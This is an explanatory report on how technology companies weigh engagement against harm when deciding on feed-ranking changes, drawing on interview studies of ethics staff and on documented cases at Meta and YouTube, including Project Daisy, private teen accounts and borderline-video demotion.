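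The comparison would be easier if each team wrote down what it intended to launch before the review began. A company could also send a random half of its borderline projects to a full review and check whether what it released differed between the two halves. Experiments are rare in this field. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to make AI fair, safe and accountable, and only two included a controlled experiment.

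### From test to launch

Most ranking changes go through an A/B test before a launch decision. For example, the team might test its doubled reply weight on 1 per cent of users. It first picks a goal metric it hopes to raise, such as the share of users who open the app on a given day. This goal usually serves a company-wide one, which several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees called a "North Star" metric. The team may also pick measures that should not get worse, such as the number of abuse reports or the share of users who say in a survey that they saw hostile posts.

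After two weeks, the company's testing software shows how the two groups differ. The team's product manager, who is responsible for what the team builds and when it ships, reviews the results with the engineers, a data analyst and perhaps someone from the integrity team. If the goal metric has risen and nothing else looks bad, the meeting is short. If a measure of harm has risen too, the product manager normally decides whether to launch, or a more senior manager does if the people in the meeting cannot agree.

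People are more likely to notice a reviewer's finding on a screen they already use than in a separate report. Ahlawat and colleagues describe ethics teams that built measures of fairness or toxicity into their companies' A/B testing software, where engineers see them beside the business metrics. The product team can still launch regardless of the results, and one participant said that getting a measure included did not mean people would act on it.

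### When engagement is easier to measure than harm

Even if everyone at the meeting takes hostility seriously, the numbers in front of them may not be equally reliable. Suppose the company surveys 5,000 users in each group, and about half say they saw hostile posts in the past week. With n people in each group and a proportion p who say yes, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the groups is

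1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 0.5 and n at 5,000, the margin is about two percentage points, so the survey cannot reliably distinguish any smaller difference from chance.

The company logs who opens the app for everyone in the test, so it does not need a survey to measure this. If each group has 2 million users and half of them open the app on a given day, the same formula gives a margin of about 0.1 points, one-twentieth of the survey's margin.

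Suppose another team tests a change meant to make the feed less hostile, and it works but slightly reduces engagement.

| | True effect of the change | Margin of error | Chance that the test detects the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who say they saw hostile posts | Down 1 point | 2 points | 17% |
| Users who open the app on a given day | Down 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 98% |

On a platform with 100 million users, the change would spare a million people hostile posts in a given week, and 200,000 fewer people would open the app on a given day. Managers could reasonably disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile, but they will never discuss it if the company has a rule against any statistically significant loss of engagement. The results will almost certainly show the loss, but the benefit will usually appear as "not significant", which busy people tend to read as "no effect".

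The same imbalance makes harmful changes more likely to launch. A change that raised both numbers by the same amounts would usually look like a clear gain in engagement with no harm. Ten such launches could raise the share of users who see hostile posts by ten percentage points, even though most of the ten surveys would have detected no increase.

The company would need about 39,000 survey answers per group, nearly eight times as many, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a one-point difference. It could also use software to classify every post it shows and count the hostile ones. This would be far more precise than a survey, but it would record what the classifier labels hostile instead of what people experienced.

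Another option is to change the rule so that a team must show that any increase in hostility is smaller than, say, one point. A survey of 5,000 people per group would usually be too small to show this, so the team would have to survey more people or wait. This would shift the burden of proof, which now often falls on whoever objects, to whoever wants to launch. A doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on engagement told Ali and colleagues that his team had to find evidence linking the platform to real-life harm, concrete enough to convince the company that slowing things down would cost it less money than carrying on. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

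### What practitioners agree on

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from interviews with people who work on AI ethics. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed product managers for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, and also ran a survey.

| | Who took part | Size | What mostly limits ethical action, in their account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | Staff responsible for ethics, mostly team leaders, at companies with more than 1,000 employees | 17 interviews, plus fieldwork | Investors' demands and fear of losing ground to competitors |
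| Ali and colleagues | Mostly ethics staff at technology companies | 25 interviews | Launch dates, performance metrics and constant reorganisation |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | AI ethics staff from eight companies, half of them at social media companies | 26 interviews | Lack of authority over products |
| Smith and colleagues | People in product management who use generative AI or build it into products | 25 interviews, 303 survey responses | Unclear expectations, and the belief that another team is dealing with it |

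Ethics staff say that product teams consult them too late. Those who spoke to Ali and colleagues often saw a product only after engineers had trained the model and were preparing to release it, when any serious change would mean missing the launch date. Things went better when they saw the product at the design stage. A scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about being brought in three months before a major launch with the message "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

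Another of their participants has adapted by mainly recommending fixes that a team can still add at the end, rather than bigger jobs such as collecting new data. If feed teams work the same way, a late reviewer might get a rule that demotes the worst replies, but would have little chance of getting the team to reconsider how much replies should count.

Ethics staff can usually measure a problem but cannot make anyone fix it, because product managers control the schedule and most of the resources. In one dispute that Ahlawat and colleagues describe, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team refused because it considered them a selling point, but it accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system. Unless the product team would have chosen those settings anyway, the review changed the launch, even though the ethics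 team did not get the restrictions it wanted most.

Product managers have little reason to give way to ethics staff, since their promotions often depend on shipping products. A manager who works on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a fix would badly hurt the product and leaving it out poses no legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road". Ethics staff have therefore learned to present their concerns as legal risks or product faults. The legal argument is more powerful, and one participant said a single lawyer could overrule any number of unhappy executives.

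Neither argument works well for the harms that worry critics of feeds. A post that sets neighbours against one another is usually lawful, and if it draws plenty of replies, the product appears to be working well. Social benefits can be just as hard to argue for. One engineer wanted to promote better local content to get people involved in civic life, but a product team resisted because such a small part of the feed would not "move their top line goals".

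All four studies found that reviewers need support from senior managers. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies going back to 2019, and more than 120 of them mention that companies give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Reviewers can also lose support quickly. The intern who was looking for evidence of harm had three bosses in three months, and each reorganisation can cut reviewers off from the colleagues they had spent months winning over.

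In the survey by Smith and colleagues, respondents who reported committed leaders were more likely to have adopted each of eight practices, such as protecting private data, testing for bias or auditing AI tools. The largest figure was for adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Respondents at companies with a policy on generative AI had 14.44 times the odds of having done it. The paper describes the practice as up to fourteen times more likely, but odds are not the same as probability. If 5 per cent of respondents without a policy did such testing, 14.44 times the odds would mean that about 43 per cent of those with one did, which is less than nine times the share.

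The policy may not be the cause either, since a company that worries about these risks might well adopt both the policy and the tests. The survey is evidence of how often people carry out ethical checks, but none of the eight practices is stopping, delaying or altering a product. A team can run every check on the list and still launch the product as planned.

### Where their accounts differ

The ethics staff in these studies mostly describe product managers as the decision-makers, but product managers told Smith and colleagues that they uphold standards set higher up and that senior managers make the important ethical decisions. Some assumed that colleagues had already dealt with the matter. One explained that so many teams handle a product before it goes to market that he trusted them to have approved it.

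Both accounts may be partly right. A product manager can turn down a reviewer's request, but cannot easily abandon a growth target set by the chief executive. Each group also has a motive to believe that the power lies elsewhere, because whoever holds it would also take the blame. Smith and colleagues worry that the chain of responsibility may have no end. At the meeting about reply weights, the product manager might take the integrity analyst's silence as approval, while the analyst says nothing because weighing the results is the product manager's job.

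The studies also disagree about how formal reviews are. Only a small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a mandatory assessment early in a product's development. Ahlawat and colleagues, whose interviews ran from February to July 2023, found some companies with several checkpoints and named people who had to approve each stage. The two studies may differ because they covered different companies, but Deng and colleagues see a trend over a longer period. In their review, studies before 2023 mostly describe improvised work by a few enthusiasts, and later ones describe dedicated jobs and routine procedures.

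Formal procedures seem to give reviewers more leverage in negotiations, but practitioners in several studies fear that they will turn into box-ticking. Metcalf and colleagues compare this danger to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures conscientiously but gradually came to treat repeated warning signs as normal. Similarly, people who have approved several launches that each slightly increased hostility may hardly notice the next increase.

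### Who agrees to be interviewed

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, but the people with the worst stories may have had the strictest legal agreements, so it is hard to say which way the sample is biased. Smith and colleagues found some interviewees through earlier ones, which probably brought in people unusually interested in the subject.

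Interviews probably also miss some of the influence that reviews have, because they rely on what people know and remember. A reviewer will remember a fight over a launch much better than a plan that an engineer quietly toned down before submitting it, and may never have heard about the change. Researchers could correct for this by watching decisions as people make them or by questioning both sides of a dispute, but only three of the 161 studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people at work.

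Some of the researchers have ties to the industry. Google funded the study of product managers, one of Ali's co-authors works there, and five of the nine researchers who wrote the 2026 review work at Microsoft. Their conclusions are critical of technology companies, so the ties do not seem to have softened them much. A more important limitation is that the studies are about AI ethics in general. Many participants worked on fairness between demographic groups or on business software, and we cannot tell from any of the studies what proportion of harmful ranking changes a review stops.

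### The managers' reply

Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that a small team could not keep auditing every product, and that product teams had their own standards, launch reviews and metrics. His point about scale is reasonable, but his claim that ethical problems "rarely surface" at a well-managed company is less convincing, because academics had publicly criticised his part of the business several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

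Reviewers can be wrong. If they check twenty unrelated measures of harm, each with a 95 per cent margin of error, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will seem to show harm from a harmless change. Precautions can also cause damage. A participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that blocking outputs that mention certain identities can erase the people who have those identities. Another said that a company introduced a list of banned terms before public demonstrations of its new products, and that the list broke some of its other systems.

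Delaying a launch can hurt users as well as shareholders. If a change would make a feed less hostile, a four-week review leaves users with the more hostile version for four more weeks. Some problems also appear only once people are using a product, which is why even a few of the ethics staff defended releasing products early and labelling them as experimental. This argument is stronger for ranking weights than for most products, because a company can quickly reverse a change to a weight, but it depends on the company continuing to check for slower effects after the launch.

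Several ethics staff thought product managers should have the final say. The scientist who had joined the major launch three months before release was frustrated that teams so often compromised on ethics to save time, but still thought the teams should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. A research leader interviewed by Metcalf and colleagues warned that employees will skip a review whenever they can if they see it as a "massive roadblock that adds no value".

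However, managers may overestimate the drawbacks of following a reviewer's advice. A trust and safety worker told Ali and colleagues that product teams often feared his suggestions would make their models less accurate, but that he had not found this to be true in practice.

Ahlawat and colleagues recommend counting how often a change exceeds the limit on a harm measure and is approved anyway. A company that also checked those changes six months later would learn whether the harm had lasted. If in most cases it had not, the company could loosen the limits, but if the harm was usually still there, the company would have good reason to let reviewers block a launch.

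## What happened to internal proposals at Facebook and Instagram

Staff who describe ethics reviews in anonymous interviews rarely identify the product, the loss the company expected or the person who made the decision. At Meta, however, leaked files and lawsuits have revealed many of these details for about ten proposals to make its products less harmful.

Integrity teams suggested changes to Facebook's ranking, and researchers who studied users' well-being suggested changes to Instagram. Most of these proposals did not come from a formal ethics review. The employees' experience shows how Meta's managers responded to evidence of harm, but not how a reviewer with the power to block a launch would have fared. The employees mostly wanted to change a product that people were already using, so if managers put off a decision, the product stayed as it was. Delay would instead help a reviewer who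 objected to a new product before its launch.

The evidence also varies in strength. A leaked memo shows what an employee wrote, but the employee may have been wrong. Much of what outsiders know about Instagram comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. Their lawyers cite internal documents and sworn testimony, but they chose the quotations to help their clients, and their conclusions are allegations. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). A court's findings of fact carry more weight, because the judge has heard both sides.

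### Proposals to make Facebook less divisive

In 2016 a Facebook researcher found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the site. She reported in a presentation that 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's recommendations. Over the next two years the company set up integrity teams and a task force called Common Ground, which looked for ways to reduce polarisation. In *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) used internal documents and interviews with people who knew the work to reconstruct what happened to the teams' ideas.

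Common Ground's staff wanted users to vilify their opponents less, but decided not to try to change anyone's opinions or stop people arguing. They proposed letting a group's moderators move an argument into a temporary subgroup, for example if two members of a parenting group fought about vaccines. They also proposed recommending a wider range of groups than people would normally come across. The team warned in mid-2018 that such changes might lower engagement. It called some of its proposals "antigrowth" and said they would require Facebook to "take a moral stance".

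Engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments had to approve every significant integrity change to the ranking. Employees nicknamed this process "Eat Your Veggies". If the departments could not agree, Mark Zuckerberg decided. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the process, said it addressed a reasonable concern that engineers might let their politics influence the platform.

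Eat Your Veggies was a formal review of proposed remedies, not of the harms they were meant to reduce. A department could therefore block a change that would have made the feed less hostile, while the existing ranking continued without further approval.

The best-documented case is "Sparing Sharing", a proposal from the News Feed integrity team, led by Carlos Gomez Uribe, to reduce the spread of posts that the most active accounts disproportionately favoured. Under Facebook's ranking, someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence than someone who interacted with 15. The most active accounts were also much more partisan than average, and some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that bots or people working in shifts ran them. Data scientists thought the change would also help against spam and foreign manipulation.

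Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of policy, objected. According to people who heard him, he asked what would happen to a troop of Girl Scouts who became heavy sharers to promote their cookies. Kaplan later said he did not remember the example but had been concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and approved the change, but cut its weighting by 80 per cent. He asked staff not to bring him anything like it again.

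Facebook dropped or weakened other proposals. Negative reviews from the policy team ended work on software to identify extremely polarised content, and the Eat Your Veggies review stopped a plan to suppress clickbait about politics more than other clickbait. Proposals that survived in weaker forms included penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news and a boost, similar to bridging-based ranking, for news stories that drew engagement from a broad range of users.

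The proposals also met political objections. Facebook had found more accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a rule against clickbait would reduce conservatives' reach more than liberals'. Republicans were already accusing the company of bias. Uribe replied that such changes had the opposite political effect in other countries. A rule can affect one side more without being unfair, but Facebook had no mandate to settle political disputes, so it had good reason to check whether its rules were fair. Kaplan said he had tried to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process and that executives had approved some of the changes. People familiar with his comments said he also called attempts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic".

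In September 2018, managers told News Feed staff that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value". If users wanted to see hostile posts about groups they disliked, Facebook would suppress only the posts that broke a specific rule. This policy did not consider the people the posts were about. The Common Ground team later disbanded. A spokeswoman told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the company had learned a lot since 2016 and had built a robust integrity team.

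### Attempts to amend the 2018 formula

Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) formula favoured posts that people were likely to reshare. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later tested reducing the formula's reward for long chains of reshares on civic and health posts. Less false content spread in these early tests, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020, Hagey and Horwitz report.

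Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to apply the change more widely. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This test was hard to pass because the company judged changes to the formula by the formula's own points. If fewer strangers saw a post and insulted its author, Facebook would record a loss, because the formula counted insults as meaningful interactions.

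In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, by then a vice-president of engineering, said the downsides of engagement signals outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Surveys had already shown that users wanted less political content, and critics had blamed Facebook for helping people organise the protests that led to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Stone responded to the wider criticism by saying that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

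Staff also questioned the weight on the angry-face reaction. In one internal document quoted in the school districts' brief, an employee pointed out that Zuckerberg had suggested using it to show dislike of a post, yet the ranking gave it four times the weight of a like. The Washington Post reported in October 2021, from leaked documents, that Facebook had cut this weight to zero in September 2020. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before. Facebook told the newspaper that it was working to reduce the spread of content that gives people negative experiences, including posts that draw an unusually large share of angry reactions.

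After the November 2020 election, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to an internal score of news publishers' quality, according to The New York Times. Large news organisations became more prominent and highly partisan sites less so. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but it lasted only a short time. Guy Rosen, who oversaw integrity work, said the company had always meant it to be temporary. Bagchi and colleagues could estimate only the combined effect of the many emergency measures in force at the time, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much this one achieved.

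### Hiding like counts and banning cosmetic filters

Project Daisy was a plan to hide the like counts on other people's posts from Instagram users. Its main purpose was to reduce social comparison, in which people feel worse because they measure themselves against others. Adam Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, announced a US test in 2019. According to documents quoted in the school districts' brief, researchers found that hiding the counts made users "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves". In the tests, advertising revenue also fell by 1 per cent and time spent fell by 0.29 per cent.

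Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice" about not counting likes but that he was unconvinced by a full launch. Instagram shelved the plan in 2020 and introduced an optional setting instead in May 2021. According to the brief, 0.72 per cent of users initially turned it on. Between January 2023 and March 2025, 3.48 per cent of young users did so.

The districts' lawyers quote an employee who called Daisy one of the clearest things Instagram could do for well-being. In other internal documents, which the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, the research team tentatively recommended a launch on Instagram but called it a judgement call. The team recommended against a launch on Facebook, where older users worried little about likes. Hiding the counts also made popular posts harder to find. The revenue estimate had a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, so the real loss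 could have been anywhere from close to zero to nearly 2 per cent.

Instagram said in 2021 that hiding like counts had helped some people and annoyed others, so it was giving everyone a choice. That is a reasonable argument for offering a setting, but it does not explain why Instagram left the counts visible by default. It could have hidden them and let people who missed them turn them back on.

The same thing happened with tools to limit time on the app. In 2021 Meta considered turning on "Take a Break", a reminder to stop after 20 minutes, for all new teenage users. According to the brief, the team could not test this because managers thought it would look bad to withdraw the feature after launch. Meta forecast that an optional version would have no effect on time spent or revenue, and that more than 99 per cent of teenagers would not use it. Only 0.45 per cent of users adopted it, so it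 cost Meta almost nothing. "Quiet Mode", which limits notifications, reached 0.26 per cent. Meta's own research had found that most users do not know about these tools and leave default settings alone, so low uptake may not mean that people do not want them.

A dispute over filters came closer to an ethics review, because Meta consulted outside experts. In October 2019 it temporarily banned Instagram effects that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to the brief, a large majority of 18 experts recommended keeping the ban because of the risks to body image and mental health. Zuckerberg, who had the final say, lifted the ban in May 2020, though Instagram would not promote the filters in its gallery. An internal list of considerations included the fear that people would go elsewhere. One senior executive, whose teenage daughter had been in hospital partly because of body dysmorphia, wrote to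 Zuckerberg that they respected the decision but thought it was wrong.

### Making teenagers' accounts private

Instagram planned research on unwanted contact for autumn 2019. Almost everyone interviewed in Los Angeles thought that younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher in charge recommended this for all teenagers, along with limits on tags, mentions and group messages from strangers. The school districts' brief uses documents and depositions (sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial) to trace what happened to the proposal next.

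The growth team, whose job was to increase the number of users, predicted that the change would "likely smash engagement". By spring 2020 it had forecast a loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. In April managers told researchers that there would be no new default settings. The researchers then published an internal note arguing that limits on strangers would stop new users from making good connections with them. That could be a real loss, especially for an isolated teenager. But the brief quotes a message asking the researchers for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made", which suggests that the argument came after the decision.

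In August 2020 Meta again considered launching private accounts by default. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching immediately. Only the growth team recommended against it, forecasting that after five years 2.2 per cent fewer teenagers would use the app each day. Meta did not launch the change that year. Of all the cases, this one is most like the formal reviews at other companies, and it shows that the number of reviewers in favour matters little if none of them can make the decision.

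An internal estimate put the benefit, to be weighed against the loss of users, at 5.4 million fewer unwanted direct-message interactions a day. The brief multiplies this by 365 and accuses Meta of allowing 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. This goes further than the estimate, because it assumes the daily number stayed the same for a year and that every unwanted message to a teenager came from an adult.

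In March 2021 Meta introduced a narrower version. New users under 16 saw a screen with the private option already selected, but existing users kept their settings. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, formerly Instagram's head of safety and well-being, testified that this was not a true default. One employee complained that the point was to look good to regulators so that they would not block a planned Instagram for children under 13. In an internal survey that July, 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past week.

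Meta applied private settings to all teenagers at the end of 2024, as part of Teen Accounts. Meta says these accounts automatically limit who can contact teenagers, and that users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions. Stone says the company has listened to parents for over a decade and "made real changes to protect teens". Teen Accounts are one such change, but Meta introduced them about five years after its researcher had recommended private accounts.

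### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to documents cited in a court filing, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. A favourable decision would have meant continuing the research and perhaps publishing it. According to Insurance Journal, the plaintiffs allege that Meta instead called off further work and blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about the company. The filing also alleges that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

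Stone said Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a fuller reply quoted by LegalReader, he described it as a pilot designed to overcome "expectation effects", and said it had failed to do so. Someone who believes Facebook makes people miserable may report feeling better after leaving it simply because they expected to. Researchers cannot easily prevent this, because participants know whether they have stopped using Facebook.

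This scientific objection is serious, but it does not show that the result was wrong. A staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. To judge between the two views, outsiders would need to know how many people took part, how large the effects were and how Meta checked for participants' expectations. When the allegations appeared in November 2025, the underlying documents were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

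The best-known quotation from the case is also weaker evidence than it first seems. An employee compared silence about bad results to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the company, includes a longer version that begins "If the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak". The employee was worried about how that would look, and may have written the message before anyone knew the results.

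Even a flawed pilot gave Meta a reason to design a better study. Whatever the motive, stopping the work left product teams without evidence they could have used to argue for changes.

### What courts have established

A New Mexico judge examined some of the same history after hearing witnesses from both sides. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes internal tests from June 2019 in which Instagram recommended similar accounts, and photos of teenagers, to people who followed minors. It also reports that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Meta had this warning before it declined to make teenagers' accounts private in 2020.

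An internal presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. Another, from June 2023, stated that teenagers had worse experiences of harmful content and behaviour than adults, and that ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms". The judge found that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement, that these harmed teenagers, and that it had not told users enough about the risks. He also found that Meta made "significant improvements" to teenagers' protections during the lawsuit.

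These findings support the general picture that Meta responded slowly or only partially to warnings. They do not establish why Meta rejected any particular proposal. The judgment does not mention Project Daisy or Project Mercury, although the judge ordered Instagram and Facebook to hide like counts from under-18s by default.

The federal court handling many of the other lawsuits, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, has not yet resolved the disputed facts. Its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes many internal documents, but when deciding such a motion a judge has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing it. The order also quotes sworn testimony in which Zuckerberg answered "Yes" when a lawyer asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

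### Which proposals succeeded

The table summarises what happened in each case.

| Proposal | Expected benefit | Engagement or revenue cost | Decision | Evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing Sharing | Less influence for hyperactive, partisan accounts; less spam | No figure reported | Approved at a fifth of the proposed strength | Insiders' accounts, in Horwitz and Seetharaman | Kaplan was concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followings |
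| Common Ground's changes to groups | Less vilification of opponents | Team expected a possible loss | Staff lost most disputes; team disbanded | Documents and insiders, in Horwitz and Seetharaman | Executives approved some changes and examined others for side effects |
| Smaller boost for long reshare chains, civic and health posts | Less false content | No figure reported | Adopted in 2020 | Leaked documents, in Hagey and Horwitz | Integrity staff work to reduce any algorithm's side effects |
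| The same change for other posts | Less false and divisive content | Zuckerberg ruled out a material loss | Refused in 2020; related tests on political posts in 2021 | Leaked memo, in Hagey and Horwitz | For politics, the downsides of engagement signals outweighed the benefits |
| No weight for angry reactions | Less misinformation and disturbing content | No loss of activity found | Adopted in 2020 | Leaked documents, in The Washington Post | It was reducing content that gives people negative experiences |
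| More weight for reliable news | Less election misinformation | No figure reported | Adopted in 2020, then withdrawn | Reporting by The New York Times | Always meant to be temporary |
| Project Daisy | Less social comparison | Revenue down 1%, time down 0.29% | Optional setting in 2021 | Leaked documents, and others quoted in a brief | Some users benefited and others were annoyed |
| Ban on cosmetic surgery filters | Less harm to body image | Feared loss to competitors | Ban lifted in 2020; filters not promoted | Documents and testimony cited in a brief | General denial of the brief's account |
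| Private accounts for teenagers | Fewer unwanted approaches | Forecast loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year | Rejected in 2020, partly adopted in 2021, extended to all teenagers in 2024 | Documents and testimony cited in a brief | General denial; points to its teen protections |
| Project Mercury | Better evidence about well-being | Not applicable | Stopped after a pilot | Allegation in a court filing | The method was flawed |

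Nobody can calculate an acceptance rate from this list. A whistleblower is more likely to copy a memo about a safety feature the company rejected than one about a feature it launched without argument. Journalists choose the most striking of the leaked memos, and plaintiffs' lawyers look for documents that help them win.

Suppose Meta's staff made 200 proposals and managers accepted 180. If leaks and lawsuits revealed ten of the rejected proposals and two of the accepted ones, the public would see a rejection rate of 83 per cent when the true rate was 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Meta did accept many changes. It introduced 63 temporary measures around the 2020 election alone, and newspapers never ran stories about most of them.

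The leaked documents are also biased in the other direction. After the decision on Daisy, one employee doubted that the company could launch any broad change for well-being. People who think that may stop making proposals, and ideas they never write down won't appear in leaked documents. The number of proposals that Meta quietly accepted is unknown, as is the number that staff gave up on before making them.

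Selection bias is less of a problem for the evidence about the reasons for decisions. Even if the private accounts case was exceptional, the documents can still show that a forecast loss of users weighed heavily in the decision. The cases also differ enough to compare, though any pattern among ten hand-picked examples is tentative.

A proposal's effect on engagement seems to have mattered a great deal to its success. The clearest lasting success was the cut to the angry reaction's weight, which did not reduce activity. When tests or forecasts showed a loss of engagement, as with Daisy and private accounts, Meta chose an optional or narrower version first. But the company protected some measures of engagement more than others. In 2018 Zuckerberg accepted that people would spend less time on Facebook in return for more interaction, which also helped to keep them coming back each day. Staff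 proposals may therefore be more likely to succeed if they reduce time spent than if they drive users away.

Meta's rules for ranking changes may add to the difficulty. The school districts' brief cites a technical document under which a ranking change could worsen safety by up to 0.24 per cent for teenagers but only 0.1 per cent for users in general. Meta's expert agreed it was "intuitively plausible" that this protected teenagers less than it should. The looser limit may have an innocent explanation, since test results are noisier for a smaller group and a strict limit would raise more false alarms. Even so, a looser limit also lets through more real harm to that group.

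Outside pressure helped some proposals and hindered others. Fear of election misinformation helped the boost for reliable news, and criticism, regulatory pressure and lawsuits preceded the wider protections for teenagers. But accusations of bias against conservatives made Facebook more cautious about reducing polarisation. Pressure often coincides with new evidence of harm, so outsiders cannot easily separate their effects. The New Mexico judge noted that Meta's improvements came during the litigation, but did not find that the litigation caused them.

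Even when Meta eventually accepted a proposal, the delay could reduce how much good it did. In late 2019, the researchers were hearing that teenagers should start with private accounts. A girl who joined Instagram at 13 that autumn would have been 18 by the time Meta made private accounts the default for everyone under 18.

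## Reviews at other companies that changed a product or failed to

Instagram took about five years to make every teenager's account private. YouTube turned down a change to its recommendations in or before 2016, then adopted much the same idea in 2019. Twitter, Axon and OpenAI have also changed products after warnings of harm, though in two of these cases the warnings did not prevent a launch or an announcement.

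Most of the evidence comes from posts in which the companies explain decisions they had already made and tend to give respectable reasons for them. Former employees, former advisers and independent researchers provide a partial check on these accounts. Only Axon had a standing ethics board. At Twitter, an ethics team studied a feature already in use, and at OpenAI, the doubts came up during an ordinary review before launch.

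### YouTube's borderline videos

Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, which owns YouTube, proposed that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules but leave them on the site. Zunger argued that people who wanted to spread harmful material soon learned where the limits were and stayed just inside them. The proposal reached YouTube's head of policy but failed.

The Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a reprint of a 2019 Bloomberg investigation, tells this story from interviews with more than twenty current and recent employees. When Zunger made his proposal, YouTube was pursuing a target of one billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in October 2016. In February 2018, a video claiming that survivors of the Parkland school shooting were actors reached the site's trending page. Policy staff suggested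 limiting recommendations there to vetted news sources, but managers refused. A spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement first and said that since 2017 its recommendations had used a measure called "responsibility", which included survey answers.

In October 2017 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, asked Google's leaders to approve a plan to pay creators according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, even for videos without advertisements. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, rejected the plan, which none of the worried employees had the power to do. Two people told Bloomberg that he feared it would feed people more of what they already believed, while a third said the plan was too complicated.

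In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting fake cures or claiming that the earth is flat. The change would affect less than 1 per cent of videos, which people could still find by searching or subscribing. To identify borderline videos, YouTube asks up to nine people to rate each video in a sample, and consults doctors about medical claims. It then trains a model to apply similar judgements to the rest of the site.

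That December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that Americans were spending 70 per cent less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The figure compared four weeks in September and October with January, when the programme began. YouTube itself defined the category, built the classifier and measured the result.

Outside researchers found a smaller improvement. For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months, starting from about 1,000 news and information channels. They used software to estimate the share of recommended videos that promoted conspiracy theories. It peaked at almost 10 per cent in late 2018, briefly fell to 3 per cent in June 2019, then rose again. When the researchers gave more weight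 to recommendations beside popular videos, the share at the end of the study was only 40 per cent lower than when YouTube announced its plan.

Both results can be right, because YouTube measured viewing time across all borderline content, whereas Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations of conspiracy videos to a viewer who was not logged in. They found that few recommended videos covered the three subjects YouTube had named in its announcement, but other conspiracy theories still appeared regularly, so YouTube may have paid most attention to the subjects that had embarrassed it.

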